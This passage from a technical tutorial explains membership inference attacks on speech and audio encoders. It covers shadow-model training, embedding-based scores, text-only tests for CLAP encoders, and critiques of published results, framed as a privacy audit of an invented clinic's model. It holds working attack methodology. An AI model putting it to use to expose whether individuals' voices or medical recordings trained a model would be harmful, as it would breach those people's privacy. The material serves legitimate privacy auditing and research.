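An AUC near 0.5 on the control is weaker evidence, because the control may respond to sound differently from the target. Fine-tuning on clinic calls could make the encoder more sensitive to the clinic's microphones than the base checkpoint is. A better control would be fine-tuned with the same recipe on similar calls from other people. A base checkpoint is also not a valid control for public recordings that may have been in its training data.

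For the recording-level test, the clinic can also fine-tune a second encoder on the 1,000 held-out recordings of the 200 training speakers. The auditor then runs the attack on this encoder but keeps the original labels. If the attack detects training recordings, its AUC should now fall below 0.5, because the clinic trained this encoder on the recordings labeled "non-members". If the attack detects a difference in sound between the two sets of recordings, its AUC should stay above 0.5.

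### When the training data are already fixed

An auditor who arrives after training cannot assign membership at random. Even and colleagues suggest a correction that gives more weight to the non-members that most resemble members. A blind classifier first estimates $\pi(x)$, the probability that a recording $x$ is a member judging only by its features. If $s(x)$ is the membership score and $n$ is the number of members, the corrected difference in average score is

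$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{members}} s(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{non-members}} \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}\, s(x).$$

When the two groups are the same size, a non-member that looks 80% likely to be a member gets a weight of 4, and one that looks 20% likely gets a weight of 1/4. A similar adjustment corrects the AUC. Even and colleagues tried it on an image classifier whose members were mostly clean pictures and whose non-members were mostly noisy ones. The correction lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 they measured with properly matched groups. It also lowered the AUC for the press-statement titles from above 0.95 to about 0.6.

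The correction works only if the blind classifier captures the differences that matter and every kind of member recording also occurs among the non-members. If all the member recordings were made with old microphones and all the non-member recordings with new ones, reweighting can't make the two groups comparable. The auditor would need old-microphone recordings that the clinic never trained on. Otherwise the clinic would have to retrain the model, either holding back some recordings at random or using canaries, which are records it inserts or leaves out at random to measure leakage.

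## Training shadow models and the attack model

An outsider attacking the clinic's encoder does not know which recordings it was trained on, and so has no labelled examples of how it responds to members. Shokri and colleagues addressed this problem for classifiers by using shadow models. The attacker studies how these models respond to the records they were trained on, and looks for the same behaviour in the target model.

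### The method

The target here is a classifier that returns a probability for each possible class. The attacker first collects records similar to the target's training data. For each shadow model, the attacker draws two sets of equal size from these records that share no records. They train the shadow model on one set, using the same method as the target, and hold out the other. Then they query the shadow model with both sets and label each output "in" if the record was in the training set and "out" if it was not. The attack model is an ordinary classifier that learns to predict this label from the output.

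```
attack_data = empty list

repeat k times:
    S_in, S_out = two disjoint random sets of the same size
    shadow = train(S_in)              # same method as the target
    for each record x with class y in S_in:
        add (y, shadow(x), "in") to attack_data
    for each record x with class y in S_out:
        add (y, shadow(x), "out") to attack_data

for each class c:
    attack[c] = train_classifier(entries of attack_data with y = c)

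# to test a record x with class y:
answer = attack[y](target(x))
```

An attacker may not know how the developer trained the target model. If the developer used an online training service, the attacker can pay the same service to train the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues did this with services from Google and Amazon, which did not disclose the type of model or the training algorithm.

They assumed that the shadow data contain none of the target's training records, which is the worst case for the attacker. The training sets of different shadow models may overlap. They used between 8 and 100 shadow models per experiment, and expected more models to improve the attack but require more computation.

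The method trains a separate attack model for each class because a classifier's outputs depend heavily on the true class. Suppose a classifier is usually 95% confident about new pictures of trucks but only 60% confident about new pictures of cats. Then 95% confidence is normal for a truck, but for a cat it suggests that the picture was in the training data. The benefit of treating classes separately may be small in practice. When Carlini and colleagues gave each class its own threshold in a loss-based attack on image classifiers, the AUC rose by about 2%, but the attack identified no more members at low false-positive rates.

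### Why the attack should transfer

The attack model trains only on the shadow models' outputs, so it can work only if the target's outputs differ between members and non-members in much the same way as the shadow models' do. Shokri and colleagues argue that similar models, trained on similar data by the same service, behave similarly. They support this with experiments rather than a proof. Training reduces the loss on whatever records the developer supplies, so the same method and kind of data should produce a similar difference between members and non-members, even when the records differ.

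### Three substitutes for real data

Shokri and colleagues also considered attackers who have no clean sample of similar records but can create records by querying the target. The attacker picks a class, starts from a random record, and repeatedly changes some of its features, keeping the changes that raise the target's probability for that class. After several failures in a row, the attacker halves the number of features changed at once. When the target's probability for the class is high enough, the attacker may add the record to the shadow data. For shopping records with 600 yes-or-no features, each finished record took 156 queries on average.

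The target model assigns high confidence to all the records made this way, including the ones the shadow models never train on, so the attack model has to learn a subtler sign of membership than high confidence.

An attacker who knows population statistics can instead draw each feature separately. For example, if 5% of shoppers buy a product, 5% of the artificial records include it. This method ignores that people tend to buy certain products together.

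Other attackers may have real but imperfect records. To simulate this, Shokri and colleagues took records of the places people had visited and replaced 10% or 20% of the features with random values. The attack's *precision*, the share of records it classifies as members that really are members, fell from 0.678 with clean data to 0.666 with 10% of the features replaced and 0.613 with 20%.

Neither kind of artificial record is promising for speech. Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail on high-resolution images, and ten seconds of audio at a standard 16,000 samples per second has 160,000 values to search. An encoder also returns no class probability to guide the search. Drawing each audio sample separately would produce noise. An attacker on a speech encoder therefore needs real recordings of similar speakers, or perhaps convincing synthetic speech.

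### What the original attack achieved

The best-known results come from attacks on models trained on 10,000 records each to sort shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. The attack's median precision across the classes was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's. With fully synthetic shadow data, its precision against Google's model was 90%. Shokri and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but their detailed results show that they are precision.

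The difference matters most for the synthetic data. In this table of attacks on Google's model, precision and the true-positive rate determine the other two columns because the tests used equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Shadow data | Shadow models | Precision | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 20 | 0.935 | 0.994 | 0.07 | 96% |
| Population statistics | 20 | 0.795 | 0.991 | 0.26 | 87% |
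| Queries to the target | 8 | 0.896 | 0.526 | 0.06 | 73% |

The attack that relied on queries was usually right when it called a record a member, but it missed almost half of the members. For a few classes, its precision was below 0.1. These classes were rare in the target's training data, so the search had trouble creating realistic examples of them. A speech attacker could have a similar problem if the shadow data lack unusual voices, which an encoder may memorise most.

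The attack on Texas hospital records was weaker. The target model predicted a patient's main procedure from other details of the stay. Shokri and colleagues report an accuracy of over 70%, but this again seems to describe precision, which was above 0.7 for half of the procedures and 0.657 across all records.

They connect these results to overfitting. The table shows some of the models that Google's service trained.

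| Training data | Classes | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 2 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 |
| Purchases | 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Purchases | 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| Purchases | 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| Purchases | 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |
| Places visited | 30 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 |
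| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |

Where the model was almost as accurate on new data as on training data, the attack did little better than guessing. But the size of the gap between the two accuracies does not by itself predict the attack's success. The gap was nearly the same for the model of places visited and the 100-class purchase model, yet the attack's precision was 0.678 on the first and 0.935 on the second. One of Amazon's purchase models was more overfitted than Google's but leaked less. Shokri and colleagues conclude that the type of model also matters, and that a model with more classes leaks more because it has to store more information about its training data.

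The method looked weaker in later tests. Carlini and colleagues repeated it with 256 shadow models on image classifiers that overfitted less. On CIFAR-10, it was 59.6% accurate, while a loss threshold with no shadow models reached 59.4%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found only 0.3% of the members. The attack model applies one rule to every record in a class, so it cannot allow for records that are easy to classify whether or not the target model trained on them. A later section explains how calibrating the score for each recording addresses this weakness.

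### Shadow models for a speech encoder

A speech encoder returns embeddings instead of class probabilities, and its training recordings may have no classes. The auditor can therefore train a single attack model on measurements computed from the embeddings.

Raw embeddings are a poor input for the attack model. Liu and colleagues gave an attack model the raw vectors from image encoders, and its accuracy was between 49.5% and 50.7% on three image collections. They explain that a single vector does not show whether the encoder has overfitted to the image. Separately trained encoders may also differ by a rotation, which changes every coordinate of the embeddings but preserves the similarities between them. A rule about particular coordinates would then not transfer from one encoder to another. Similarities between embeddings avoid this problem, and the next section explains how to turn them into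 membership scores.

In the invented clinic example, suppose 400 other volunteers also made 10 recordings each, with the same microphones at the same sites. The auditor uses these recordings as shadow data and starts each shadow encoder from the same base checkpoint as the clinic's encoder. The recording-level attack then works as follows.

```
attack_data = empty list

repeat 5 times:
    speakers = 200 random volunteers from the second pool
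    R_in  = 5 random recordings of each speaker
    R_out = the other 5 recordings of each speaker
    shadow = fine_tune(base_checkpoint, R_in)   # the clinic's recipe
    for each recording x in R_in:
        add (features(shadow, x), "in") to attack_data
    for each recording x in R_out:
        add (features(shadow, x), "out") to attack_data

attack = train_classifier(attack_data)

# to score a recording x from the original pool:
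score = attack(features(target, x))
```

The random selection differs for each shadow encoder, so the same recording can be "in" for one and "out" for another. This makes it harder for the attack model to succeed by recognising particular recordings.

The auditor should test the attack on a shadow encoder before using it on the target, so they keep the fifth shadow encoder and 100 volunteers out of attack training. If each random selection takes half of those 100 and half of the other 300, the attack model trains on 6,000 labelled recordings from four encoders. The auditor then tests it on 500 recordings from the fifth encoder.

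Suppose the attack's AUC is 0.66 on the fifth shadow encoder and 0.62 on the clinic's own 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members (both AUCs are invented). The attack has transferred fairly well. The result of the audit is 0.62, because only that AUC was measured on the clinic's encoder.

The speaker-level attack uses the same shadow encoders, but some of the labels change.

| Recordings for each shadow encoder | Recording-level label | Speaker-level label |
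|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training recordings | in | in |
| 1,000 held-back recordings of the same speakers | out | in |
| 2,000 recordings of the other 200 volunteers | not used | out |

Each example in this attack is a person, represented by several recordings. Chen and colleagues include both training recordings and held-back recordings as examples of members, because an attacker rarely knows whether the developer used any of the recordings they have. The attack model trained on both kinds did much better than a model trained on one kind when the attacker had some of each, but worse when all the attacker's recordings were of the kind the other model was trained on. Chen and colleagues also train a separate attack model for each number of recordings per person, much as Shokri and colleagues train one for each class.

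Chen et al. and Liu et al. each used a single shadow model, which can supply many labelled examples if its dataset is large. For a small dataset like the clinic's, several shadow encoders provide more examples and make the attack less dependent on random variation in one training run.

### When the encoder is too large to retrain

Carlini and colleagues could train a small image classifier in six minutes, so 256 shadow models would take about a day on one machine. Pretraining a large speech encoder can take days on many processors, so few auditors could repeat it even ten times.

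Substitutes that need fewer resources make the attack less reliable and can hide a leak, but they do not bias an audit toward finding a leak that does not exist. The auditor still measures the AUC on the target's own members and non-members. If these groups are properly matched and the encoder has retained nothing about its members, an attack model trained only on shadow data will have an AUC of 0.5 on average, however poor the shadow models are.

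The hypothetical clinic can avoid most of the computation by repeating only the fine-tuning. Its 1,000 training recordings were first used at that stage, so the shadow encoders can reproduce the way the encoder was trained on them. This audit cannot detect leaks about people in the base checkpoint's pretraining data, because every shadow encoder starts from that checkpoint and none can show how an encoder behaves without those people's data. The auditor also has to update the same parts of the network as the clinic did. Updating only the last few layers would take less computation, but could change what the shadow encoders memorise.

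If the recordings at issue were in the pretraining data, the auditor could pretrain smaller shadow encoders. Carlini and colleagues attacked a public 34-layer image classifier using 18- or 50-layer shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members they identified fell only from 5% to 4%. But Teixeira and colleagues lost much more accuracy when they attacked a speech-recognition model using shadow models with the wrong architecture. Carlini and colleagues also found that larger models of the same family leak more. The difference between members and non-members may therefore be weaker in a small shadow encoder than in the target, and the threshold the attack model learns may not suit the target.

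Smaller shadow datasets may do less harm. Liu and colleagues varied theirs between 5,000 and 25,000 images, and the attack's accuracy hardly changed. They also used shadow encoders trained on 10,000 images each to attack CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The attack was 66% to 75% accurate, but this is weak evidence that such small shadow datasets are enough. The researchers did not have CLIP's training data, so they used images from web searches as presumed members. They made non-members by pasting pairs of images together, and the attack may have detected the pasting rather than membership.

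A public encoder with documented training data could serve as a ready-made shadow model, but suitable non-members are hard to find. For an encoder trained on LibriSpeech, the corpus's test part is a poor source, because Dong and colleagues could separate it from the training part almost perfectly using acoustic measurements alone. An attack model trained on the two parts would probably learn how they differ in sound. That would not help it on the clinic's matched recordings, and the resulting AUC near 0.5 could be mistaken for evidence that the target doesn't leak. A public encoder is more useful if its developer held back a random sample of the data and a blind baseline cannot tell that sample from the rest, although its training recipe will probably still differ from the target's.

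An auditor who has the membership list doesn't need shadow models and can train the attack model directly on the target's outputs. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) used membership labels from training logs to audit encoders of heart signals. They set the attack's threshold on one group of people and tested it on others. They acknowledge that the attack may have partly detected the source of the data, because the non-members came from different datasets than the members.

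The clinic could train the attack model on half of its training speakers, test it on the other half, and then swap the halves. This is an easy way to check whether the encoder leaks, but it overstates what an outsider could do, because an outsider has no labelled outputs from the target. It also leaves fewer speakers for training the attack model than a large shadow pool would.

### Signs that the shadow models are misleading

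The auditor can check how well the shadow models match the target by using recordings that none of them trained on. The measurements used in the attack should be distributed similarly across all the encoders. Suppose that altered copies of an unseen recording have an average similarity of 0.90 in the shadow encoders but only 0.80 in the target (invented numbers). The attack model would classify almost every recording as a non-member. Its accuracy would be near 50%, even if members still tended to score higher and the AUC was well above 0.5. The auditor could correct the threshold using known non-members of the target, but this would not help if members differ from non-members in a different way in the target than in the shadow models.

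Carlini and colleagues tested shadow models whose training recipe differed from the target model's. The attack weakened most when the shadow models used the wrong *data augmentation* (the random changes that a developer makes to training examples). A mismatched optimiser (the algorithm that updates a model's weights) had little effect.

Special training steps can also matter. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) studied image classifiers trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool them. This training raised the membership advantage by up to 4.5 times. Shadow models trained without that step would be poor examples of such a target for the attack model to learn from.

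An attack can have a higher AUC when its shadow models are trained on mismatched data. When Carlini and colleagues trained shadow models on pictures from a different source, their attack identified fewer members at low false-positive rates, but its AUC was much higher. They could not explain this result. A high AUC is therefore not a reliable sign that the shadow data are suitable.

Shadow models may also overfit more than the target, especially if they train on fewer recordings for the same number of passes. Chen and colleagues varied a speaker encoder's training from 40 to 1,800 passes and found that their attack generally worked better as overfitting increased. An attack can therefore look much stronger on overfitted shadow models than it will on the target. The auditor can detect the extra overfitting by comparing the loss on training recordings with the loss on held-out ones, for the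 target and for each shadow model. If the gap is larger in the shadow models, stopping their training earlier should narrow it.

Like a blind baseline, an attack model trained and tested on the same people with the same labels can succeed by recognising voices. This could happen if the auditor trained a shadow encoder on the target's own training speakers, or trained the attack model directly on the target's outputs without separating the speakers. Two signs of this are that the AUC falls sharply on new speakers and that the attack also succeeds against the base checkpoint, which never trained on the clinic's recordings. Chen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the speakers into five separate groups: members and non-members for the target, members and non-members for the shadow model, and a fifth group used only for comparison.

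An attack that seems to work on a real product may not be detecting membership. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.85 against Microsoft's speaker-recognition service, but they did not know whose voices Microsoft had trained it on. They counted speakers from an English-language collection as members and Mandarin speakers as non-members, so the attack could have succeeded by detecting the language.

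If an attack works on held-out shadow models but not on the target, the result is hard to interpret. The target may leak less than the shadow models, or the attack may not have transferred. To investigate, the clinic's auditor can train a new attack model on the target's own outputs, using different speakers for training and testing. If the new attack succeeds, the encoder leaks and the attack trained on shadow models missed it. If the new attack also fails, the leak may be small, or the measurements taken from the embeddings may not capture it.

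## Turning embeddings into membership scores

A classifier's confidence in the right answer can serve as a membership score. A speech encoder returns only vectors, so the auditor compares pairs of vectors that training pushes together or apart. This effect should be stronger for members than for non-members, because training acts directly on the members' pairs.

A single embedding reveals little about membership, even when the attack model is trained on true membership labels. Pu and Takhirov (2024), in *Embedding Attacks Project*, took embeddings from inside five classifiers of images, text and purchases, and trained attack models on those of known members and non-members. These attacks had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.61. Attacks that used the classifiers' losses had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.78, and did better on all but one classifier.

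### Comparing frames and comparing recordings

The simplest score for one recording is the average distance between its frame embeddings. For frames $h_1, \dots, h_m$, Tseng and colleagues compute

$$S_{\text{recording}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(h_i, h_j),$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs.

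For a speaker with $n$ recordings, they average the frames of each recording into one vector and then compute the average similarity between these vectors:

$$S_{\text{speaker}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} s(\bar{h}_i, \bar{h}_j),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. In both cases a higher score points to membership. A recording therefore looks like a member if its frames differ a lot, while a speaker looks like a member if their recordings resemble each other.

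The vectors $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v_3 = (0, 1)$ each have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

| Pair | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1, v_2$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $v_1, v_3$ | 0 | 1 |
| $v_2, v_3$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If these are the frames of one recording, its score is $(0.2 + 1 + 0.4)/3 \approx 0.53$. If they are the averaged embeddings of three recordings by one speaker, the speaker's score is $(0.8 + 0 + 0.6)/3 \approx 0.47$. The auditor can interpret these scores only by comparing them with those of other recordings or speakers.

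The training of wav2vec 2.0 gives some reason to expect a larger frame distance for members. The network has to pick out the true sound unit for a hidden frame from decoys taken from the same recording, which is easier if its outputs for different moments differ. This link is indirect because training compares the outputs with sound units, not with each other. The expected direction is less clear for HuBERT, because its training gives all frames in a cluster the same target, which could pull some frames together while pushing others apart. The score also depends on what the recording contains. A recording with long pauses has many similar frames, whether or not the encoder trained on it.

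The speaker score best suits speaker-recognition encoders, whose training pulls embeddings of the same person's recordings together. Neither wav2vec 2.0 nor HuBERT uses speaker labels in training, so any effect on the similarity between a member's recordings would be a by-product.

### Comparing altered copies of one recording

An auditor with a single recording can alter it in several ways and compare the embeddings of the copies. This suits encoders that use *contrastive learning*, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to matching inputs and different vectors to others. In one common version, the developer makes two altered copies of every picture in a batch. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the network's outputs for two copies of the same picture, the loss is

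$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(s(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant and the sum covers all the other copies in the batch. The loss is low when the two copies match each other much better than they match anything else. An overfitted encoder should achieve this more fully for pictures in its training data.

In EncoderMI, Liu and colleagues make ten altered copies of a picture and compute the 45 similarities between them. They sort the similarities and feed them to a small neural network trained on a shadow encoder. On CIFAR10, averaging the similarities and applying a threshold was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the network, so most of the evidence is in the average. Cosine similarity worked best, probably because the encoder's training used it.

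They also tried a score similar to comparing frames, in which they cut each image into nine patches and compared the central patch with the others. This score was right only 65% to 69% of the time on three image datasets. For an encoder trained on altered copies, comparing those copies seems to reveal more about membership than comparing parts of a single input.

Among speech encoders, the closest equivalent is a network trained to give similar embeddings to different snippets of one recording. The attacker's alterations should resemble those used in training. Liu and colleagues' attack was weaker when the target had been trained with fewer of the alterations the attacker used. Chen and colleagues found that adding noise to voice recordings did not help their speaker-level attack and sometimes made it worse. Cutting the recordings into overlapping 3.2-second pieces, much as developers do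 in training, worked better. With ten recordings per speaker, it raised the TPR from 12% to 25% at an FPR of 0.1%.

In the invented clinic's recording-level attack, the attack model could receive 46 measurements for each recording: the average frame distance and the 45 sorted pairwise similarities between ten altered copies. The attack model can learn from the shadow encoders whether a large frame distance suggests membership or non-membership, so the auditor doesn't have to decide this in advance.

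### Using the encoder's own loss

An attacker who has the weights, including the layers used only in training, can compute the loss that the encoder was built to reduce. For a hidden frame $t$, the main part of wav2vec 2.0's loss is

$$L_t = -\log \frac{\exp(s(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{q \in Q_t} \exp(s(c_t, q)/\kappa)}.$$

Here $c_t$ is the network's output, $q_t$ is the true sound unit, $Q_t$ contains that unit and the 100 decoys, and $\kappa$ is a constant. If all 101 candidates fit equally well, the loss is $\ln 101$, or about 4.6. The membership score is the negative of the average loss over the hidden frames. The hidden frames and decoys are chosen at random during training, so the auditor should average the score over several random choices.

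The loss is the most directly justified score, since training reduces it on members. In speech recognition, Teixeira and colleagues found that losses revealed more about recordings than transcription errors did. But users of the clinic's interface receive only frame embeddings, so they cannot compute the loss.

Labels can partly make up for this. Pu and Takhirov trained a substitute for a classifier's final layers on its embeddings and the correct labels, and used the substitute's losses for the attack. On an image classifier, this raised the attack's AUC from 0.55 to 0.69. The finding matters for anyone who plans to share embeddings together with labels such as diagnoses.

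### Training an attack on guessed labels

Tseng and colleagues also trained a neural network to replace the fixed formulas, without using shadow models. Their attacker uses the basic formula to score recordings from speakers who were not in the target's training data. The attacker then labels the 500 highest-scoring recordings "member" and the 500 lowest-scoring ones "non-member", although all 1,000 are non-members, and trains a network on these *pseudo-labels*. The speaker-level attack works the same way but uses only one speaker for each label.

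They attacked four self-supervised encoders: HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, TERA and CPC. The members came from LibriSpeech's training set. The non-members came from its development and test sets or from VCTK, a separate speech corpus. The table gives the AUCs of the trained attack.

| Encoder | Recordings, LibriSpeech non-members | Recordings, VCTK non-members | Speakers, LibriSpeech non-members | Speakers, VCTK non-members |
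|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.936 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.925 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| TERA | 0.920 | 0.876 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPC | 0.827 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The basic formulas did much worse. Across several versions of HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and TERA, their AUCs were 0.58 to 0.77 for recordings and 0.60 to 0.97 for speakers.

A TERA model trained on 100 hours of speech had a speaker-level AUC of 0.774, compared with 0.602 for one trained on 960 hours. The model trained on less data therefore leaked more about speakers, although Tseng and colleagues conclude from the basic results that training an encoder on less data slightly reduces this leak.

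### Why the 2022 results may not show a leak

Differences between the corpora probably explain much of these AUCs. Tseng and colleagues did not test this by running the attack on an encoder that had never trained on LibriSpeech, but Dong and colleagues later separated LibriSpeech's training and test parts almost perfectly using acoustic measurements alone. Tseng and colleagues got similar results with VCTK and took this as a sign that their choice of non-members had not caused the attack's success. But VCTK is a different corpus, so it may differ even more from the members in microphones, rooms and style of speech.

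The LibriSpeech groups also differed in difficulty. All the members came from a part labelled "clean", while the non-members included parts labelled "other", whose speakers a speech recogniser transcribed less accurately. Suppose half of the non-members are "other" recordings, and a score ranks them all below the members but is no better than chance at separating clean non-members from members. Its AUC is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, close to the best basic result for recordings, even though the score uses no information about membership.

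Tseng and colleagues played the recordings backwards before submitting them to encoders trained on normal speech. The trained recording-level attack's score hardly changed on HuBERT (0.932) or wav2vec 2.0 (0.927), but fell to 0.616 on TERA. They present this as evidence that reversing the training audio would be a poor defence. But reversal preserves background noise and much of the microphone's effect, so the HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 results also fit an attack that relied on recording conditions.

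The trained attack may also have been tested on some of its training recordings, because these apparently come from a group that is also in the test. Tseng and colleagues take the pseudo-labelled recordings from their non-members and don't mention setting any non-members aside for the test. The instructions for the official code, RayTzeng's *s3m-membership-inference*, use the folder of member recordings for training instead, and don't mention a held-out group either.

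This overlap is a flaw, but probably not the main cause of the high AUCs. It involves at most 1,000 recordings or two speakers, and the pseudo-labels split those recordings evenly between "member" and "non-member", whatever their true status. A network that memorised the labels would therefore make some scores more accurate and others less accurate.

Chen and colleagues point out a further problem with the speaker-level results: the recordings used to test the training speakers were themselves training recordings.

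Chen and colleagues later tested both versions of the speaker-level attack on five speaker-recognition encoders and three datasets, using only recordings that the encoders had not trained on. They reported the better version's AUC for each encoder and dataset, and these AUCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.97. They list the same AUCs for a plain average of the similarities, so the trained network apparently never beat the average. In the 2022 tests, by contrast, a network trained on just two speakers raised the AUC from 0.774 to 0.995 on the TERA model trained on 100 hours of speech. The large gain from training the attack network may therefore be specific to the 2022 tests, but the basic speaker score can detect membership in encoders built for speaker recognition.

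### Comparing a speaker with other people

A speaker-recognition encoder learns to place embeddings of the same person's recordings close together and those of different people far apart. The average similarity between a speaker's embeddings measures only the first effect. SLMIA-SR, an attack by Chen and colleagues, measures both. Its hypothesis is that the embeddings of a speaker in the training set are closer to each other, and further from other people's, than those of a speaker outside it.

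The attack computes 103 measurements for each speaker. The 21 *within-speaker* features summarise how similar the speaker's recordings are to each other and to their average, using the mean, maximum, minimum and spread. The 82 *between-speaker* features summarise in the same way the distances between the speaker and a separate group of people, comparing single recordings or averages of the speaker with single recordings or averages of the others. The within-speaker features need at least two recordings of the speaker, so an attacker with only one can use only the between-speaker features.

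A small neural network learns from these measurements on a shadow speaker-recognition system, and the attacker then applies it to the target.

Chen and colleagues tested this on English speech from VoxCeleb-2 and LibriSpeech and Mandarin speech from KeSpeech. They trained five speaker-recognition systems on each dataset. Within a dataset, members and non-members came from the same source, which avoids the most obvious weakness of the 2022 tests. The table shows the range across the five systems when the attacker used all available recordings of each speaker, none of which the target had trained on.

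| Dataset | Training recordings per speaker | AUC, average similarity only | AUC, SLMIA-SR | TPR, SLMIA-SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb-2 | about 95 | 0.785–0.904 | 0.835–0.965 | 5.6–33.8% at 0.1% FPR |
| LibriSpeech | about 59 | 0.732–0.974 | 0.856–0.994 | 6.8–66.5% at 0.2% FPR |
| KeSpeech | about 16 | 0.624–0.768 | 0.700–0.880 | 1.6–10.5% at 0.1% FPR |

With only ten recordings per speaker, the AUCs were 0.774 to 0.920 on VoxCeleb-2, 0.827 to 0.994 on LibriSpeech and 0.686 to 0.885 on KeSpeech. The TPRs at these low FPRs ranged from 0.8% to 62.1%, but they are uncertain because a single unusual non-member could change them considerably. The test had 1,222 non-member speakers each for VoxCeleb-2 and KeSpeech and 521 for LibriSpeech, so each of these FPRs allows only about one false positive.

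Chen and colleagues suspect that KeSpeech speakers were harder to detect because the encoders had trained on fewer recordings of each. If so, the invented clinic's encoder, with only five training recordings per speaker, may leak less about speakers than these results suggest. But the clinic has far fewer speakers, which could make each one easier to memorise.

The training objective also seems to matter, but its effect seems to vary by dataset. On LibriSpeech, the two systems trained to classify speakers gave the lowest AUCs, 0.856 and 0.897. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which does less to directly make embeddings of the same person's recordings match. But on VoxCeleb-2, one of these two systems gave the highest AUC of the five systems.

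Hiding the embeddings offered little protection. Against one system trained on VoxCeleb-2, the attack using all the features reached an AUC of 0.819 with similarity scores alone and 0.834 with embeddings.

An attack that uses only scores can need many requests. Chen and colleagues reduced them by joining several recordings into one long file and registering many people at once. For one group of between-speaker features, this cut the requests from 400 to 30, while the AUC stayed at about 0.69 to 0.70.

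They also suggest, but did not test, a way to do without shadow models. An attacker could create artificial voices with a text-to-speech system, treat them as known non-members of the target's training data, and use their scores to set a threshold. Synthetic speech may differ from real speech in ways that affect the embeddings, so the threshold might not work for real non-members.

### Encoders trained on sound and text

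*Contrastive language-audio pretraining* (CLAP) uses recordings paired with written descriptions. One network turns sound into a vector, another does the same for text, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. If a recording was paired with a description of its speaker, an unusually close match between their vectors can suggest membership.

*Gibberish is All You Need for Membership Inference Detection* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests that use this match and need no shadow models. In the simpler test, PRMID, the auditor submits a person's recording with their description and many strings of random characters. If the description repeatedly ranks near the top, the test counts the person as a member. This could produce false positives, because a capable encoder may match a man's voice to a description of a man better than to gibberish, even if it trained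 on neither the voice nor the description.

The other test, USMID, uses only the description $t$. The auditor starts with random audio and adjusts it step by step until its embedding is as close as possible to the embedding $v_t$ of the text. After repeating this $n$ times from different starting points, the auditor has the embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and measures how well they fit the text and how much they vary:

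$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(v_i, v_t), \qquad D(t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v_i - \bar{v} \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average of the $n$ embeddings. Members should have a closer fit and less variation. To find out what is normal for non-members, the auditor makes the same measurements for 100 strings of gibberish, which are almost certain not to be in the training data. Four anomaly detectors learn from these, and the test calls a person a member if at least three of them find the description abnormal.

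To know who the members were, the researchers trained CLAP encoders on LibriSpeech and on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The table shows the accuracy of each test.

| Training data | Recordings per person | PRMID | USMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 1 | 89.8% | 91.3% |
| LibriSpeech | 50 | 90.1% | 93.1% |
| Common Voice | 1 | 78.4% | 81.8% |
| Common Voice | 50 | 81.0% | 82.3% |

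On Common Voice with one recording per person, a quarter of the people USMID classified as members were not in the training data. One possible reason is that the detectors are trained only on gibberish, so they may flag any meaningful description as abnormal. Real descriptions of people known to be outside the training data would make a better comparison group.

USMID scored higher than three attacks that use shadow models, including SLMIA-SR, which reached 70% to 84%. But this does not show that USMID is a better attack, because the shadow-model attacks were aimed at other kinds of audio encoder.

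Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, extend the text-only test to image encoders and call it UMID. They state that the auditor needs gradients, which an ordinary interface doesn't provide. Their text-only accuracies for audio are the same as those in the 2025 paper, so they are not independent confirmation. They also report that one test takes about 0.6 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with their stated setting of 100,000 gradient steps.

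These tests also depend on the text, because they check whether a training example has exactly the description $t$. For Common Voice, a language model had written the descriptions from details such as age and gender. An outsider who knows only a celebrity's name may not be able to guess the description the developer used. The tests don't apply to an encoder trained on sound alone, as the invented clinic's could have been.

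### Which score fits which audit

The choice of score depends on what the attacker receives and whether the audit is about recordings or speakers.

| Score | What the attacker needs | Unit tested | Training that makes it plausible | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between frames | Frame embeddings | Recording | Telling moments of one recording apart | Tseng and colleagues |
| Similarity between altered copies | One embedding per copy | Recording | Matching altered copies or snippets | Liu and colleagues, on images |
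| Negative training loss | Weights and training layers | Recording | Any training that reduces the loss | Teixeira and colleagues, on speech recognition |
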